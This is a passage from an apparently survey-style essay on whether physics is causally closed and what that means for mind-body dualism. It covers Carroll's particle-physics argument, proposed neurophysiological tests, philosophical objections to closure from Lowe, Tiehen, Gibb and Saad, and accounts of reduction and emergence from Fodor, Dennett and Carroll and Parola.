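3. It could be wrong about everyday life in only two ways: the known fields might behave differently, or there might be unknown fields.
4. Experiments and the general framework rule out any difference in the known fields large enough to matter.
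5. Any unknown fields have particles that are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.
6. So there is good reason to think that the basic laws behind everyday life are completely known.

In a quantum field theory, particles are small excitations of fields. An *effective* theory also has a built-in limit on the energies at which it should be accurate. Newton's law of gravity had no such limit, so nobody could tell from the law itself that it would fail slightly for the orbit of Mercury. For the first step, Carroll relies on an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a theory obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, contains particles at low energies, and does not let distant experiments affect one another, it should look like a quantum field theory at low energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

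The limit concerns the energy with which individual particles interact, not the total energy of a large object. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, and removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6. The motion of a bullet gives each of its protons only about 0.01 electron volts. The reactions in a living brain therefore involve energies more than a billion times below the tested limit.

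An effective theory allows infinitely many small corrections to the behaviour of the known fields, but they shrink as the energy falls. At 10 electron volts, a typical correction is reduced by a factor of ten billion (10¹¹/10), and others by the square of that. Carroll assumes that the coefficients of these corrections are not enormous, which is what physicists find in the cases they can calculate.

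### Looking for unknown particles and forces

An unknown particle might still affect the brain, but it would have to interact with ordinary matter much more than neutrinos do. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person's body in a lifetime, and only about one interacts with an atom there.

Physicists can search for such particles because of a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. The same mathematics gives the likelihood of both processes. A particle collider can therefore produce any particle that can push electrons around in a brain.

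X itself could pass through the detectors unseen, but it would leave indirect evidence. The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, produced millions of Z bosons, heavy particles that quickly decay into lighter ones. Every extra kind of particle that a Z can decay into makes it decay faster, which widens the range of energies at which it appears. Physicists express the unseen decays as a number of neutrino types. The Core Theory has three, and the result Carroll cites is 2.9840 ± 0.0082, about two standard errors below three. In 2020 Patrick Janot and Stanisław Jadach revised this to 2.9963 ± 0.0074, after corrections to the estimated rate of collisions. The revised figure agrees well with three and rules out another particle that interacts as strongly as a neutrino and has less than half the mass of the Z.

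Heavier particles could exist, but there cannot be many nearby, because that many would outweigh the known amount of dark matter. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, there could be at most about three in a litre of space, or four in a brain.

A new force might also come from a field whose particles interact too weakly to detect individually, as with gravity. Experimenters have looked for such a force by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials. Over distances greater than a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity, which is itself far too weak to matter between nerve cells. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

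The limits are loosest at distances about the size of an atom, where a new force could be up to a millionth as strong as electromagnetism. Two charged particles an atom's width apart have an electrical energy of about 14 electron volts, so the new force would add at most about 0.000014 electron volts. The thermal energy at body temperature is about 0.027 electron volts, nearly two thousand times greater, so random motion in a cell would drown out the effect of the new force on each pair of particles.

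### Mental properties in the electron

Some dualists and panpsychists would add mental properties to known particles. Carroll asks what would happen if electrons could be "happy" or "sad" independently of their physical state. Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding up contributions from every state the particles can be in. An electron has two spin states, and its antiparticle has another two. If these particles could also be happy or sad, there would be more contributions to add, and electrons would scatter at visibly different rates.

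Chemistry would change too. No two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state, so only two, with opposite spins, fit into the lowest energy level. If electrons could also have either of two moods, four would fit. Lithium's three electrons would then all be in the lowest level, and lithium would lack the loosely held outer electron that makes it react readily with water.

A panpsychist can avoid this result by saying that all electrons have the same mental state, or that their mental states depend entirely on their physical ones. Neither version changes the predictions of physics. The third option is that mental states do not follow the rules of quantum theory, but then the panpsychist has to say what rules they do follow.

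Strong emergence conflicts with quantum field theory in another way. In the Core Theory, each field responds only to the fields at the same point of space and time, so an electron in a brain follows the same equations as an electron in a rock. On Broad's view, the arrangement of a whole living body could affect how an electron in it moves, even if nothing at the electron's location were different. Carroll describes one way this might work, in which an electron's mass or charge depends on how complex its surroundings are. As with Lowe's changing constants, energy and momentum would not be conserved unless something else made up the difference.

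Carroll also sees no physical reason why the laws should change inside a brain. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, far more than physicists collide at once, but they are spread thinly. If we divide the brain into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a natural unit of length for an electron, there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

### From a few particles to a brain

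Carroll acknowledges that his argument assumes "that the world is entirely physical". If that is false, he writes, "all bets are off". The assumption matters in the third step, which lists known fields and unknown fields as the only possible sources of error. An interactionist believes in a third source, a mind that is not a field. The argument has the same flaw as Dennett's when it is used against interactionists.

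Pitts adds that an extra term in the electron's equation could be zero in every particle accelerator and nonzero in brains. He agrees with Carroll that if unknown physical fields carried psychic powers, physicists should have found them by now. But a soul would not have to act wherever there are electrons. He also doubts that its influence would overthrow modern physics, because physicists already know how to calculate what quantum fields do in curved space and time, where an outside influence varies from place to place.

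Carroll concedes that particle physics experiments usually involve only a few particles, so they do not necessarily rule out laws that begin to operate in very complex systems. He also describes a force that electrons, protons and neutrons might produce together in a human brain but not in a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully. His point about the emptiness of the brain does not exclude such a force, because emergentists think that organisation matters, not density.

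Still, there is evidence from systems between two colliding particles and a human brain. Chemists and materials scientists study samples of more than 10²⁰ atoms and explain their behaviour with the same electrons, nuclei and electrical forces. Hodgkin and Huxley's results on the squid's nerve fibre extend this evidence to a working part of an animal. Broad expected new laws in systems as simple as chemical compounds, but quantum mechanics later removed the need for them. An emergentist now has to suppose that a new law begins somewhere between an isolated nerve fibre and a thinking brain. The evidence from simpler systems makes such a law less likely but doesn't test for it, because nobody can solve the equations of the Core Theory for a whole nerve cell and compare the answer with what the cell does.

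Carroll's argument is therefore strong evidence against new physical forces in the brain and against mental properties that behave like physical ones. But it mainly shifts the burden of proof when the proposed influence is a soul or a law that applies only to brains. Anyone who believes in such an influence should say how the equations change, and interactionists have so far offered only sketches.

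### Testing closure in living tissue

Experimenters cannot in practice run the most obvious test, which is to measure the energy that enters and leaves a single nerve cell. A human brain uses about 20 joules each second, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per nerve cell. Detecting one extra push of 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules in a second would require measuring the cell's energy to one part in 50 billion. Pitts points out that physicists rarely test conservation directly even in simpler systems, because the formula for energy depends on the theory they are using. They usually test whether the theory's equations of motion hold, then check that those equations do not vary with time.

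The equivalent test in a brain would be to see whether ion channels open as often as physics predicts. Experimenters can press a fine glass tube against a cell's membrane and record the current through a single channel as it opens and closes. The odds that the channel is open depend on the energy difference between its open and closed states. If a mind shifted this difference by an amount δ in favour of opening, the odds would be multiplied by

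e^(δ/kT)

where kT is the thermal energy of 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A shift of a tenth of kT would raise the odds by about 10 per cent, so a channel that would otherwise be open half the time would be open 52.5 per cent of the time. About 20,000 independent observations with the mental influence, and as many without it, would be enough to tell the two apart with high confidence. This test would also detect a lawful mental force that leaves the total energy unchanged, which no energy measurement could do.

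Keeping everything else the same would be difficult. An animal that wants water differs in its hormones and brain activity from one that does not, and both affect channels by ordinary physical means. Experimenters would have to measure the voltage, temperature and chemistry around the channel and compare only cases in which they matched. If a difference remained, they would naturally look next for a physical cause they had missed. There would be strong evidence against closure only if the difference still correlated with what the animal wanted after every such search had failed.

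A tiny bias in many channels could add up, so the experimenters would also need to test whole cells. They would record all the signals that reach a cell in an awake brain, calculate when it should fire, and compare this with when it does. Each cell has about 7,000 connections on average, based on Carroll's figures of 700 trillion connections and 100 billion nerve cells in the brain. If the cell always fired as predicted, the experiment would set an upper limit on the strength of any mental influence, like the limits on a fifth force.

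It would also matter which cells the experimenters recorded, and when. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke, whom Pitts quotes, thought the evidence from all branches of neuroscience was a formidable challenge to belief in a soul. He considered only one version of that belief even remotely defensible, in which the soul acts on the brain for a few special purposes, such as free will. Recordings from a thirsty animal would not test this version. Experimenters would need to record from a person's brain during a decision that the dualist regards as free.

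## Objections to the principle itself, from 2000

Some objections to closure concern the wording of the principle and the idea of a cause, so even perfect recordings from a waking brain would not answer them.

### Too weak or too strong

In *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, E. J. Lowe set two requirements for any version of closure. It must imply that some mental events are physical when combined with the claims that mental events have physical effects and that overdetermination is not routine. It must also be weak enough for evidence to support it, and not simply assert what dualists deny. Lowe thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to meet both requirements.

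The simplest version, that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, fails the first demand because causes form chains. Here Lowe gives a definite structure to his idea that a mental event explains an apparent coincidence among nerve events. When the wind blows a slate off a roof and it kills a man who is walking past, the two meet by chance. But if a jealous neighbour had rigged a tripwire to the slate, the man's own approach would have brought it down. Lowe suggests that a mental event could connect two chains of nerve events, much as the tripwire connects the man and the slate. In this version the mental event does act on later nerve events. If the mental event is thirst, the structure looks like this:

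| Time | Nerve events | Thirst | Are the nerve events at this time enough for the movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 and B1 | Not yet present | Yes, because they also cause the thirst |
| 2 | A2 and B2 | Present | No |
| 3 | A3 and B3 | Has done its work | Yes |
| 4 | The arm moves | | |

The movement has a sufficient physical cause at time 1 and another at time 3, so this version of closure is true. Yet a non-physical thirst helps to move the arm, and it is not redundant, because A1 and B1 would not have led to the movement without it. This structure suits an emergentist who thinks minds arose naturally in a universe that was once wholly physical.

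Physicalists can rule out a mental link between a physical cause and its physical effect by adopting a stricter version of the principle, which requires a sufficient physical cause at every moment when the effect has a cause. Lowe finds this extravagant. Suppose there is good evidence that a brain event was enough to cause a movement 100 milliseconds later, and that it did so through a mental event 90 milliseconds before the movement. The stricter version requires another sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and at each of the infinitely many moments in between, before anyone has looked for one. Lowe adds that even this version would allow the mental link if the mental event occurred at the same instant as its physical cause, which he thinks is possible.

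Papineau's requirement that the physical cause be immediate deals with the last case. Physiologists do not need separate evidence for each of the infinitely many moments. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations give the rate at which a nerve's voltage is changing at any moment from the state of the membrane at that moment, so a successful prediction supports them for the whole course of the impulse. Lowe's structure conflicts with such equations because the physical state of the brain at time 2 would not determine what happened next. Two brains in the same physical state could go on to do different things. Lowe thinks a scientist who studied only physical events would miss the thirst. That may be true, but the scientist could still discover that something was missing.

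Lowe makes another proposal for stronger versions of the principle, on which all the immediate causes of a physical event are physical, as are the causes of those causes, and so on back. He suggests that a mental event could cause a fact instead of an event, namely the fact that certain brain events cause a certain movement, and so not be part of the chain of causes. To show that this idea makes sense, he describes a world with no first moment, in which every physical event has a sufficient earlier physical cause. If God chose that this world should exist, the choice would explain why its events cause what they do without being one of the causes in the sequence.

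God's choice in this example determines a whole world, including its laws, whereas a person chooses at a particular time in a world that already has laws. If the brain events and the laws are enough to cause the movement, the choice has nothing left to determine, and if they are not, the movement has no sufficient physical cause. Lowe replies that some causation may not fall under laws, but he doesn't explain how such causation would work in a brain.

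Lowe's complaint that strong versions of the principle beg the question is fair against what Montero calls strong causal closure, but not against Papineau's version, which allows redundant causes. Papineau's version seems to meet both of Lowe's demands, if the physiological evidence is good enough.

### Causes that remove obstacles

Something can help cause an effect by removing an obstacle to it. In Ned Hall's often-used example, a bomber is flying to destroy a target. An enemy plane would shoot it down, but a fighter escorting the bomber shoots the enemy down first. Without the fighter the target would have survived, so the fighter seems to be a cause of the target's destruction. Yet the fighter passed no energy to the target. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the fighter prevents the enemy from preventing the bombing.

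In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen uses double prevention to argue that physics does not imply closure. He begins with a game of billiards in which the cue ball knocks the eight ball into a pocket. He then imagines a world where ectoplasm, a non-physical substance, stops the eight ball. The ball's energy disappears, so energy is not conserved in that world. A third world also contains "prevectoplasm", another non-physical substance, which always stops the ectoplasm before it can interfere. There the eight ball reaches the pocket, just as it does in our world, and nothing breaks a physical law. A non-physical law guarantees that the prevectoplasm always stops the ectoplasm, so the conservation of energy in that world is not an accident.

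But if the prevectoplasm had not acted, the ball would have stopped. Tiehen concludes that the prevectoplasm is a non-redundant cause of the ball reaching the pocket. Closure is therefore false in a world with all our physical facts and laws, so those facts and laws cannot imply closure.

Whether closure fails in the third world depends on what "sufficient" means. If a cause is sufficient when it is enough given the laws, then the cue ball's impact is sufficient, because the laws of mechanics hold in the third world as they do in ours. Closure in its standard version is then true, and the example shows instead that an effect with a sufficient physical cause can also have a non-physical cause that is not redundant. That is still a problem for the argument that minds are physical, which assumes that two such causes would overdetermine the effect. If "sufficient" instead means enough whatever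 non-physical things might intervene, closure does fail in the third world. But on that reading it also fails in our world, because ectoplasm could have existed here.

The usual reply is that removing an obstacle is not causing. On theories like Phil Dowe's, one thing causes another only through a process involving quantities such as energy or momentum. The fighter has no such connection with the target, and the prevectoplasm has none with the ball. Tiehen answers that saving closure this way could also rule out much ordinary mental causation, which may work by double prevention. When a nerve signals a muscle to contract, for example, the muscle releases calcium, which shifts a protein that was blocking the fibres from gripping one another. If removing an obstacle is never causing, then even physicalists must deny that thirst causes anyone to reach for a glass.

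Gibb (2015), in *The Causal Closure Principle*, uses the reply to argue against closure itself. Someone throws a rock at a vase behind a barrier, someone else presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. On the theory that causes must transfer energy or something similar, pressing the button does not cause the breakage. But the remaining causes, such as the rock's momentum and the vase's fragility, are not sufficient, because the vase would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. The breakage therefore has no sufficient cause of any kind, and neither does any other event that depends on the removal of an obstacle. If closure requires every physical effect to have a sufficient physical cause, it is false. If it covers only effects that have a sufficient cause, as in Montero's wording, it does not apply to the breakage, or to an arm movement that happens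 because a mental event has removed an obstacle.

Gibb thinks minds might work this way. In this example, Fred wants to keep still, but he has pins and needles and wants even more to move his hand. A neuron fires that will move the hand unless something stops it. His wish to keep still would stop it, but his stronger wish to move blocks the weaker one. Both wishes are non-physical, yet only physical events cause the movement. Gibb supposes that the brain event that leads to the neuron's firing also produces the stronger wish, so that the weaker one never interferes. A physiologist would therefore find no gap in the chain of nerve events.

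One can amend closure to cover anything that enables an effect as well as anything that causes it. Gibb objects that evidence could hardly support the amended principle, since nobody could observe the mental enabling. This is true, but on her model minds as a whole make no difference to what bodies do, which is close to what interactionists dislike about epiphenomenalism. If Fred had neither wish, the neuron would still have fired and his hand would still have moved. The wish to move matters only because it blocks another non-physical wish, just as the prevectoplasm matters only because of the ectoplasm.

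### Physics without causes

Bertrand Russell thought physics had no use for causes, and in 1913 he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" (quoted in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*). Tiehen sets out two reasons that Russell's successors give for a similar view. The first is that causes normally come before their effects, but basic equations such as Newton's second law work equally well in both directions of time.

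The second reason is that these equations do not connect one local event with another. To calculate from them that President Kennedy would die in Dallas in 1963, one would need to know the state, at some earlier time, of everything close enough for light from it to have reached him. Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle shot is one detail of that state. The equations give no more reason to call the shot the cause than to choose the publication of a well-known philosophy article in 1951. Since they also work backwards in time, they give just as much reason to choose a later event, such as the 1993 World Series.

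Unlike Russell, most of his successors accept that there are causes, but they think causes belong to less basic sciences and somehow arise from basic physics. If they are right, closure is not a law of basic physics, and its defenders have to explain what a physical cause is. Tiehen adds that the defenders also lose evidence, because particle physics no longer supplies examples of physical events with physical causes. The loss is probably not serious for the debate about minds, because the voltage-clamp experiments on nerves are as clear a case of cause and effect as any in science.

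Tiehen also raises a worry about whether causation itself is physical. If consciousness is not physical, it may turn out to have no effects, and physicalists use that threat to argue that it is physical. They cannot argue the same way about causation, because a relation of cause and effect cannot turn out to be causally idle. They need another argument, perhaps that a world without extra non-physical relations is simpler. Tiehen suspects that an appeal to simplicity would then establish physicalism about everything and make closure unnecessary. But the usual complaint about Smart's appeal to simplicity is that his theory leaves out what thirst feels like, and far fewer people would make a similar complaint about causation. A physicalist can therefore reasonably use the argument from simplicity for causation and the argument from closure for minds.

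Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, object to closure on the basis of a particular theory of causes, which defines them by what one could manipulate. Heating a room changes the reading on a thermometer, but tampering with the reading does not heat the room, so the temperature is the cause. Newton's law f = ma contains no such direction. To add one, they write

a := f/m

which means that anyone who sets the force thereby sets the acceleration, and not the other way round. Because physics uses only the ordinary equals sign, they argue, "physical causal closure" has no definition in physics. Physics requires only that physical states at one time determine physical states at other times.

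Ohmura and Kuniyoshi describe a system in which closure is false although physics is deterministic. Its upper level selects a goal, in the form of an equation, and a feedback process adjusts the lower-level parts until they satisfy it. In causal terms, the selection changes the parts, so they do not depend on lower-level causes alone. Replacing every assignment (:=) in the description with an equality (=) turns it into a description of an ordinary physical system with no extra forces. But Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the upper level, which they call mental, consists of physical things. A physicalist can therefore accept the whole model and call the selection a physical cause. The model is a counterexample only to the narrower claim that the lower level is closed.

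Their account of what physics requires suggests a way to restate closure without using the word "cause":

*The complete physical state at one time, together with the laws of physics, fixes the physical states at later times, or fixes their chances.*

Loewer's argument for physicalism already starts from a premise like this. The premise avoids Russell's objection because it relates whole states, as the equations do. It also covers the case of Gibb's vase, because the complete physical state after the explosion includes the fact that no barrier stands in the rock's way. Experimenters can test it without first settling what causes are.

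However, the restated principle does not by itself conflict with mental causation. As in Bennett's test, it creates a problem only for dualists, who think that the same physical state could have occurred without the thirst. The principle implies that the arm would still have moved in that case, so the thirst makes no difference of its own. A dualist can accept this and still call thirst a cause, as Saad does in his delegatory dualism. The prevectoplasm can also remain a cause. The restated principle rules out only non-physical causes that would change what physics predicts, and evidence is unlikely to support a much stronger principle.

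### What makes closure true

Philosophers have also asked why closure is true, if it is. In *Grounding Causal Closure*, Tiehen points out that similar principles are easy to find. There are no unicorns, so every physical event that has a cause has a cause that is not a unicorn. That principle is the first premise of the following argument, in the form that Saad (2024), in *Grounding Causal Closure or Something Near Enough*, gives it:

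1. Every physical effect has a cause that does not involve a unicorn.
2. Every event involving a unicorn causes some physical event.
3. Physical effects with causes of the first kind do not have unicorn causes as well.
4. So there are no events involving unicorns, and hence no unicorns.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the argument does not reveal any causal defect in unicorns. The first premise is true only because there are no unicorns. If they existed, they would leave hoofprints like any other heavy animal, and the premise would be false. Tiehen gives a similar argument about a harmonica he does not own. The argument would not reveal a defect even if the premise were a necessary truth. Some philosophers think that unicorns could not have existed. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a unicorn would have trouble making hoofprints.

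Physicalists often say that dualism has a special problem with causation. According to Tiehen, this is so only if closure is true for a reason that would still hold if dualism were true. He considers several possible reasons, all about the nature of causation: perhaps a cause must stand in some spatial relation to its effect, resemble it, fall under a strict law, or possess energy or momentum. Each of these requirements would prevent a non-physical mind from moving an arm, but Tiehen, who is a physicalist, finds them all much less plausible than physicalism. He thinks closure is true only because nothing non-physical exists. If there were non-physical minds, he says, they would move matter and closure would be false.

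This is a good objection to the claim that non-physical minds would have been powerless, but a weaker one to the use of closure as evidence. Suppose that rangers trace every hoofprint in a forest to a horse. They then have good reason to think that no unicorns walk there, even though any unicorn there would have left prints. They believe that horses made all the prints because they traced them, not because they already believed that unicorns do not exist. Similarly, physiologists who found a sufficient physical cause for every nerve impulse would have evidence against non-physical causes without assuming physicalism. Tiehen denies that anyone has independent evidence of this kind for closure, but the work on nerves, though incomplete, seems to provide it.

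Saad, a dualist, tries to meet Tiehen's demand on the physicalists' behalf. He replaces closure with a much weaker premise that would be true even if dualism were:

1. Every physical event that has any causal influence on it has a physical influence on it.
2. Every mental event is sufficient for some physical event.
3. If a physical event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause influences it.
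4. So every mental event is physical.

Saad argues that the first premise is true because physical events happen in space and time, and matter has at least some small effect on every event there that has a cause. Even if a soul moved an arm, the arm's weight would affect exactly how it moved. Now suppose that thirst is sufficient for some tiny event in the brain. The first premise implies that something physical influences that event, and the third implies that nothing distinct from the thirst does, so the physical influence must be the thirst itself.

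The second premise is the obvious one to challenge, because thirst is not sufficient for reaching. A thirsty person with a paralysed arm does not reach. Saad answers that thirst might still be sufficient for its immediate effects, such as a change in a very small region of the brain or in the probability of some event there. If a few mental events are not sufficient even for effects like these, physicalists can weaken the premise to cover only most mental events. They could also look for premises that use a notion of cause stronger than mere influence but weaker than sufficient cause.

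The first premise, however, gives a dualist a reason to doubt the second. If matter influences everything that happens in the brain, then thirst may never produce anything there by itself. On Descartes's view, for instance, the soul moved fine matter that was already in motion, and the result depended on both. A dualist who accepts this kind of joint action can grant Saad's first and third premises and reject the second. To rule out joint action, physicalists need to show that the physical causes were sufficient on their own, which is the stronger version of closure that Saad was trying not to rely on.

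### Buhler's challenge and Vicente's defence

Buhler (2020), in *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure*, doubts that there is evidence for any useful version of closure. Like Pitts, he thinks appeals to conservation laws exclude non-physical causes only by begging the question. He concludes that people who reject closure or suspend judgement are no less reasonable than people who accept it, but he does not conclude that closure is false.

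Buhler mainly objects to the argument from scientific progress, which Melnyk and Papineau both use. They reason that scientists have found physical causes for many effects that were once mysterious, so the remaining mysteries probably have physical causes too. Buhler replies that the solved cases are a biased sample, because scientists look only for physical causes. He adds that one could also argue that some effects may have no physical cause, since we might expect to have found the remaining physical causes by now if they existed. He considers this argument hasty too, but no more so than the first.

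Buhler also rejects the argument that closure must be true because scientists succeed when they assume it. A mathematician might make great progress by treating every problem as mathematical, but she should not conclude that mathematics can solve problems of friendship and politics. He suspects that confidence in closure comes more from temperament than from argument.

Scientists often check whether the physical causes they have identified are enough to explain an effect, which weakens the charge of bias. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked only for physical causes of Mercury's motion, but they still noticed that the known ones did not fully account for it. Hodgkin and Huxley's calculated nerve impulse could have had the wrong shape or speed, which would have shown that they had left something out. Buhler's rival argument also relies on the unsolved problem of why brain processes come with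 experience. This example is doubtful because the problem is to explain experience, not a physical effect for which nobody can find a physical cause. His charge of bias is stronger for the waking human brain, where nobody has yet been able to check in comparable detail.

*On the Causal Completeness of Physics* (Vicente, 2006) offers an earlier and more careful defence of closure. Vicente agrees that closure is not true by definition, that no physical law directly implies it, and that people can read the history of science in different ways. Some theoretical biologists, for example, think that a living cell directs its molecules much as a basketball team directs its players, and see each discovery about complex systems as evidence against closure.

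Vicente's solution is to replace "cause" with something physicists measure. One option is to treat causation as the action of forces. Another, based on Dowe's theory, is to treat a physical effect as a change in a conserved quantity, such as an object's energy, momentum or charge, and its cause as the opposite change somewhere else. Physicists can look for these changes, so the two sides would find it harder to disagree about what the evidence is.

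This does not rule out non-physical causes by logic alone. Vicente imagines "odd-energy", a non-physical quantity into which ordinary energy can turn and from which it always returns. When neurons fired, some of their energy would become odd-energy, which would turn back a moment later and move the arm. A physicist would see energy leave one place and arrive at another after an unexplained delay. Vicente thinks there is good inductive evidence that no such delays occur. The same evidence counts against Lowe's mental link, if the link takes up energy from one set of nerve events and passes it on to the next. Vicente concludes that people should accept closure as the default until someone produces evidence against it.

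The defence depends on theories of causation that are open to dispute. Double prevention is particularly difficult, because on Dowe's theory the fighter does not cause the target's destruction. Vicente expects belief in closure to survive even if these theories fail, since people held it before they had the theories.

He also suggests that physicalists would do better with a narrower premise than the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. They can say that bodily movements have sufficient causes in the nervous system. This premise does not cover the big bang, miracles or anything else outside the body, so most of Buhler's examples do not affect it. A dualist who rejects it has to hold that the physical causes of a movement are insufficient somewhere between the brain and the muscles. The dualist has most room to disagree about the brain activity that leads to a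 decision, because physiologists understand it far less well than the later stages, from the motor nerves to the contracting muscle.

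## The standing of non-physical descriptions, from 1958

Biologists, economists and historians rarely mention particles. If physics is closed, physical causes are enough to produce every movement of a bee or a banknote, which raises the question of what other descriptions of these things add. In the 1950s some philosophers expected that physics would eventually, step by step, explain what the other sciences explain.

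### Reduction by steps

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam sorted the things in the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Things at each level consist of things from the level below. For Oppenheim and Putnam, one theory reduces another if it explains every observation that the other explains and is at least as well organised for the amount it explains. In a micro-reduction, the reducing theory is about the parts of the things that the other theory describes.

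In "Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis" (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam thought it absurd to explain even the simplest psychological regularity directly from subatomic physics. But they argued that micro-reductions, which explain wholes by their parts, can be chained together. If the behaviour of nerve cells explains the laws of psychology, biochemistry explains the nerve cells, and atomic physics explains the biochemistry, then atomic physics explains psychology in principle, even though nobody could carry out the derivation for a single person.

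Reduction would be too easy if scientists could invent any terms they liked. Someone could "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms have the property Tran, where Tran means being an atom of a transparent substance. Oppenheim and Putnam therefore required the theories at each level to use the terms scientists normally use there. Whether reduction is possible then depends on what scientists find, and Oppenheim and Putnam proposed that it is possible only as a working hypothesis.

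In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) accepted that every event any science describes is a physical event, but denied that the laws of every science must therefore reduce to physics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same goods but one contains more silver, people keep that one and spend the other. Economists can state laws about monetary exchange, but an exchange may involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these, and every other kind of money people could invent, would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or".

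Fodor rejected the suggestion that the whole list is a physical property and that physics has a law about it, because joining laws with "or" does not produce another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrate, and a law that friction produces heat. But in his view it is not a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat.

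His account also explains why psychological laws have exceptions even if physical laws have none. If thirst can take a hundred physical forms, and only ninety-nine of them lead to drinking, then the law that thirsty people drink has an exception, even though every physical law involved holds. Psychologists could remove the exception by dividing thirst into a hundred kinds, but they would lose the general law.

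It is odd that the same economic laws apply to all forms of money if those forms have so little in common physically. Fodor himself later asked the question that Loewer (2009) takes up in *Why is there anything except physics?* For money, part of the answer is that traders treat a coin and a cheque alike if they expect other people to accept both, so most of the physical differences between the two do not affect what the traders do next.

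### Patterns that compress and predict

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a test for whether a description picks out something real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program generated all six by printing five black bars and adding different amounts of random error.

Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead describe the bars and list the dots that are wrong. Ten bits can identify any dot, so a picture with nine errors needs about 90 bits plus a short description of the bars. The saving shrinks as the errors increase and disappears in the last picture, where the errors hide the bars completely. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

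Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. One might bet on the next dot using a simple rule that often fails, and the other using a complicated rule that fails less often but takes longer to apply. If both make money, Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them is right.

He then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. This rule is the complete physics of the grid. Yet an arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict, without applying the rule to any cell, that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further along the diagonal if nothing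 gets in its way.

In principle, one could even build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes and program it to play chess. An observer who knew it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs and desires works the same way. We can easily predict that people will duck if someone throws a brick at them, because they see it coming and don't want to get hurt. Nobody could make the prediction by following the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. But a precise definition doesn't always make a concept useful. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity but useless for predicting anything.

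Fodor thought that a useful pattern in behaviour does not make beliefs real unless the brain also contains structures that correspond to them, like formulae in an inner language. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce orderly behaviour without any such formulae. Dennett's test shows that someone who ignored beliefs would miss a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. It does not show that a belief causes the ducking, which is the issue in Kim's exclusion argument.

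Wallace (2024) uses Dennett's idea of patterns to help explain how physics itself can describe the same matter as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another, though he thinks it is only part of the explanation. Gładziejewski (2025) develops the idea for everyday objects in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*.

### Levels with their own laws

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a more exact condition for a successful higher-level description. Many physical states correspond to one higher-level state, and there are two ways to predict the next higher-level state. One can apply the physical law and then translate the result, or translate first and then apply the higher-level law. The description succeeds if both ways give the same answer, at least approximately:

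Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a))

Here a is the physical state, E is the physical law that takes it one step forward, F is the higher-level law, and Φ is the translation. Astronomers can predict the earth's orbit from the position and momentum of its centre of mass, ignoring everything else about its particles. Most other ways of discarding information would make prediction impossible. For example, someone who kept only the exact state of the atoms in one teacup could not predict where the earth would be next month.

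Sometimes the translation is a short formula. The density of a fluid, for example, is the mass of the particles in a small volume divided by that volume. In other cases the translation is little more than a list, as with the cells that make up a glider and, it seems, Fodor's forms of money. What counts as money can also depend on distant facts. A forged banknote might match a genuine one atom for atom and differ only in where it came from. Carroll and Parola allow for this too, and give the example of a treaty, which affects what countries do but is not any particular collection of particles.

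The same condition applies when laws give only probabilities. Suppose a system has four physical states. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. The table gives the probability of each next state.

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 | Chance that the next group is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group A) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 (group A) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
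| 3 (group B) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 (group B) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The physics of this system is complete, because each state fixes the chances of the next. But the groups also have complete laws of their own. A leads to B with chance 0.3, and B leads to B with chance 0.6. Learning that the system is in state 2 and not state 1 helps to predict the next state, but it adds nothing to the prediction of the next group. The same is true further ahead. From either state in A, the chance of being in B two steps later is

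0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39

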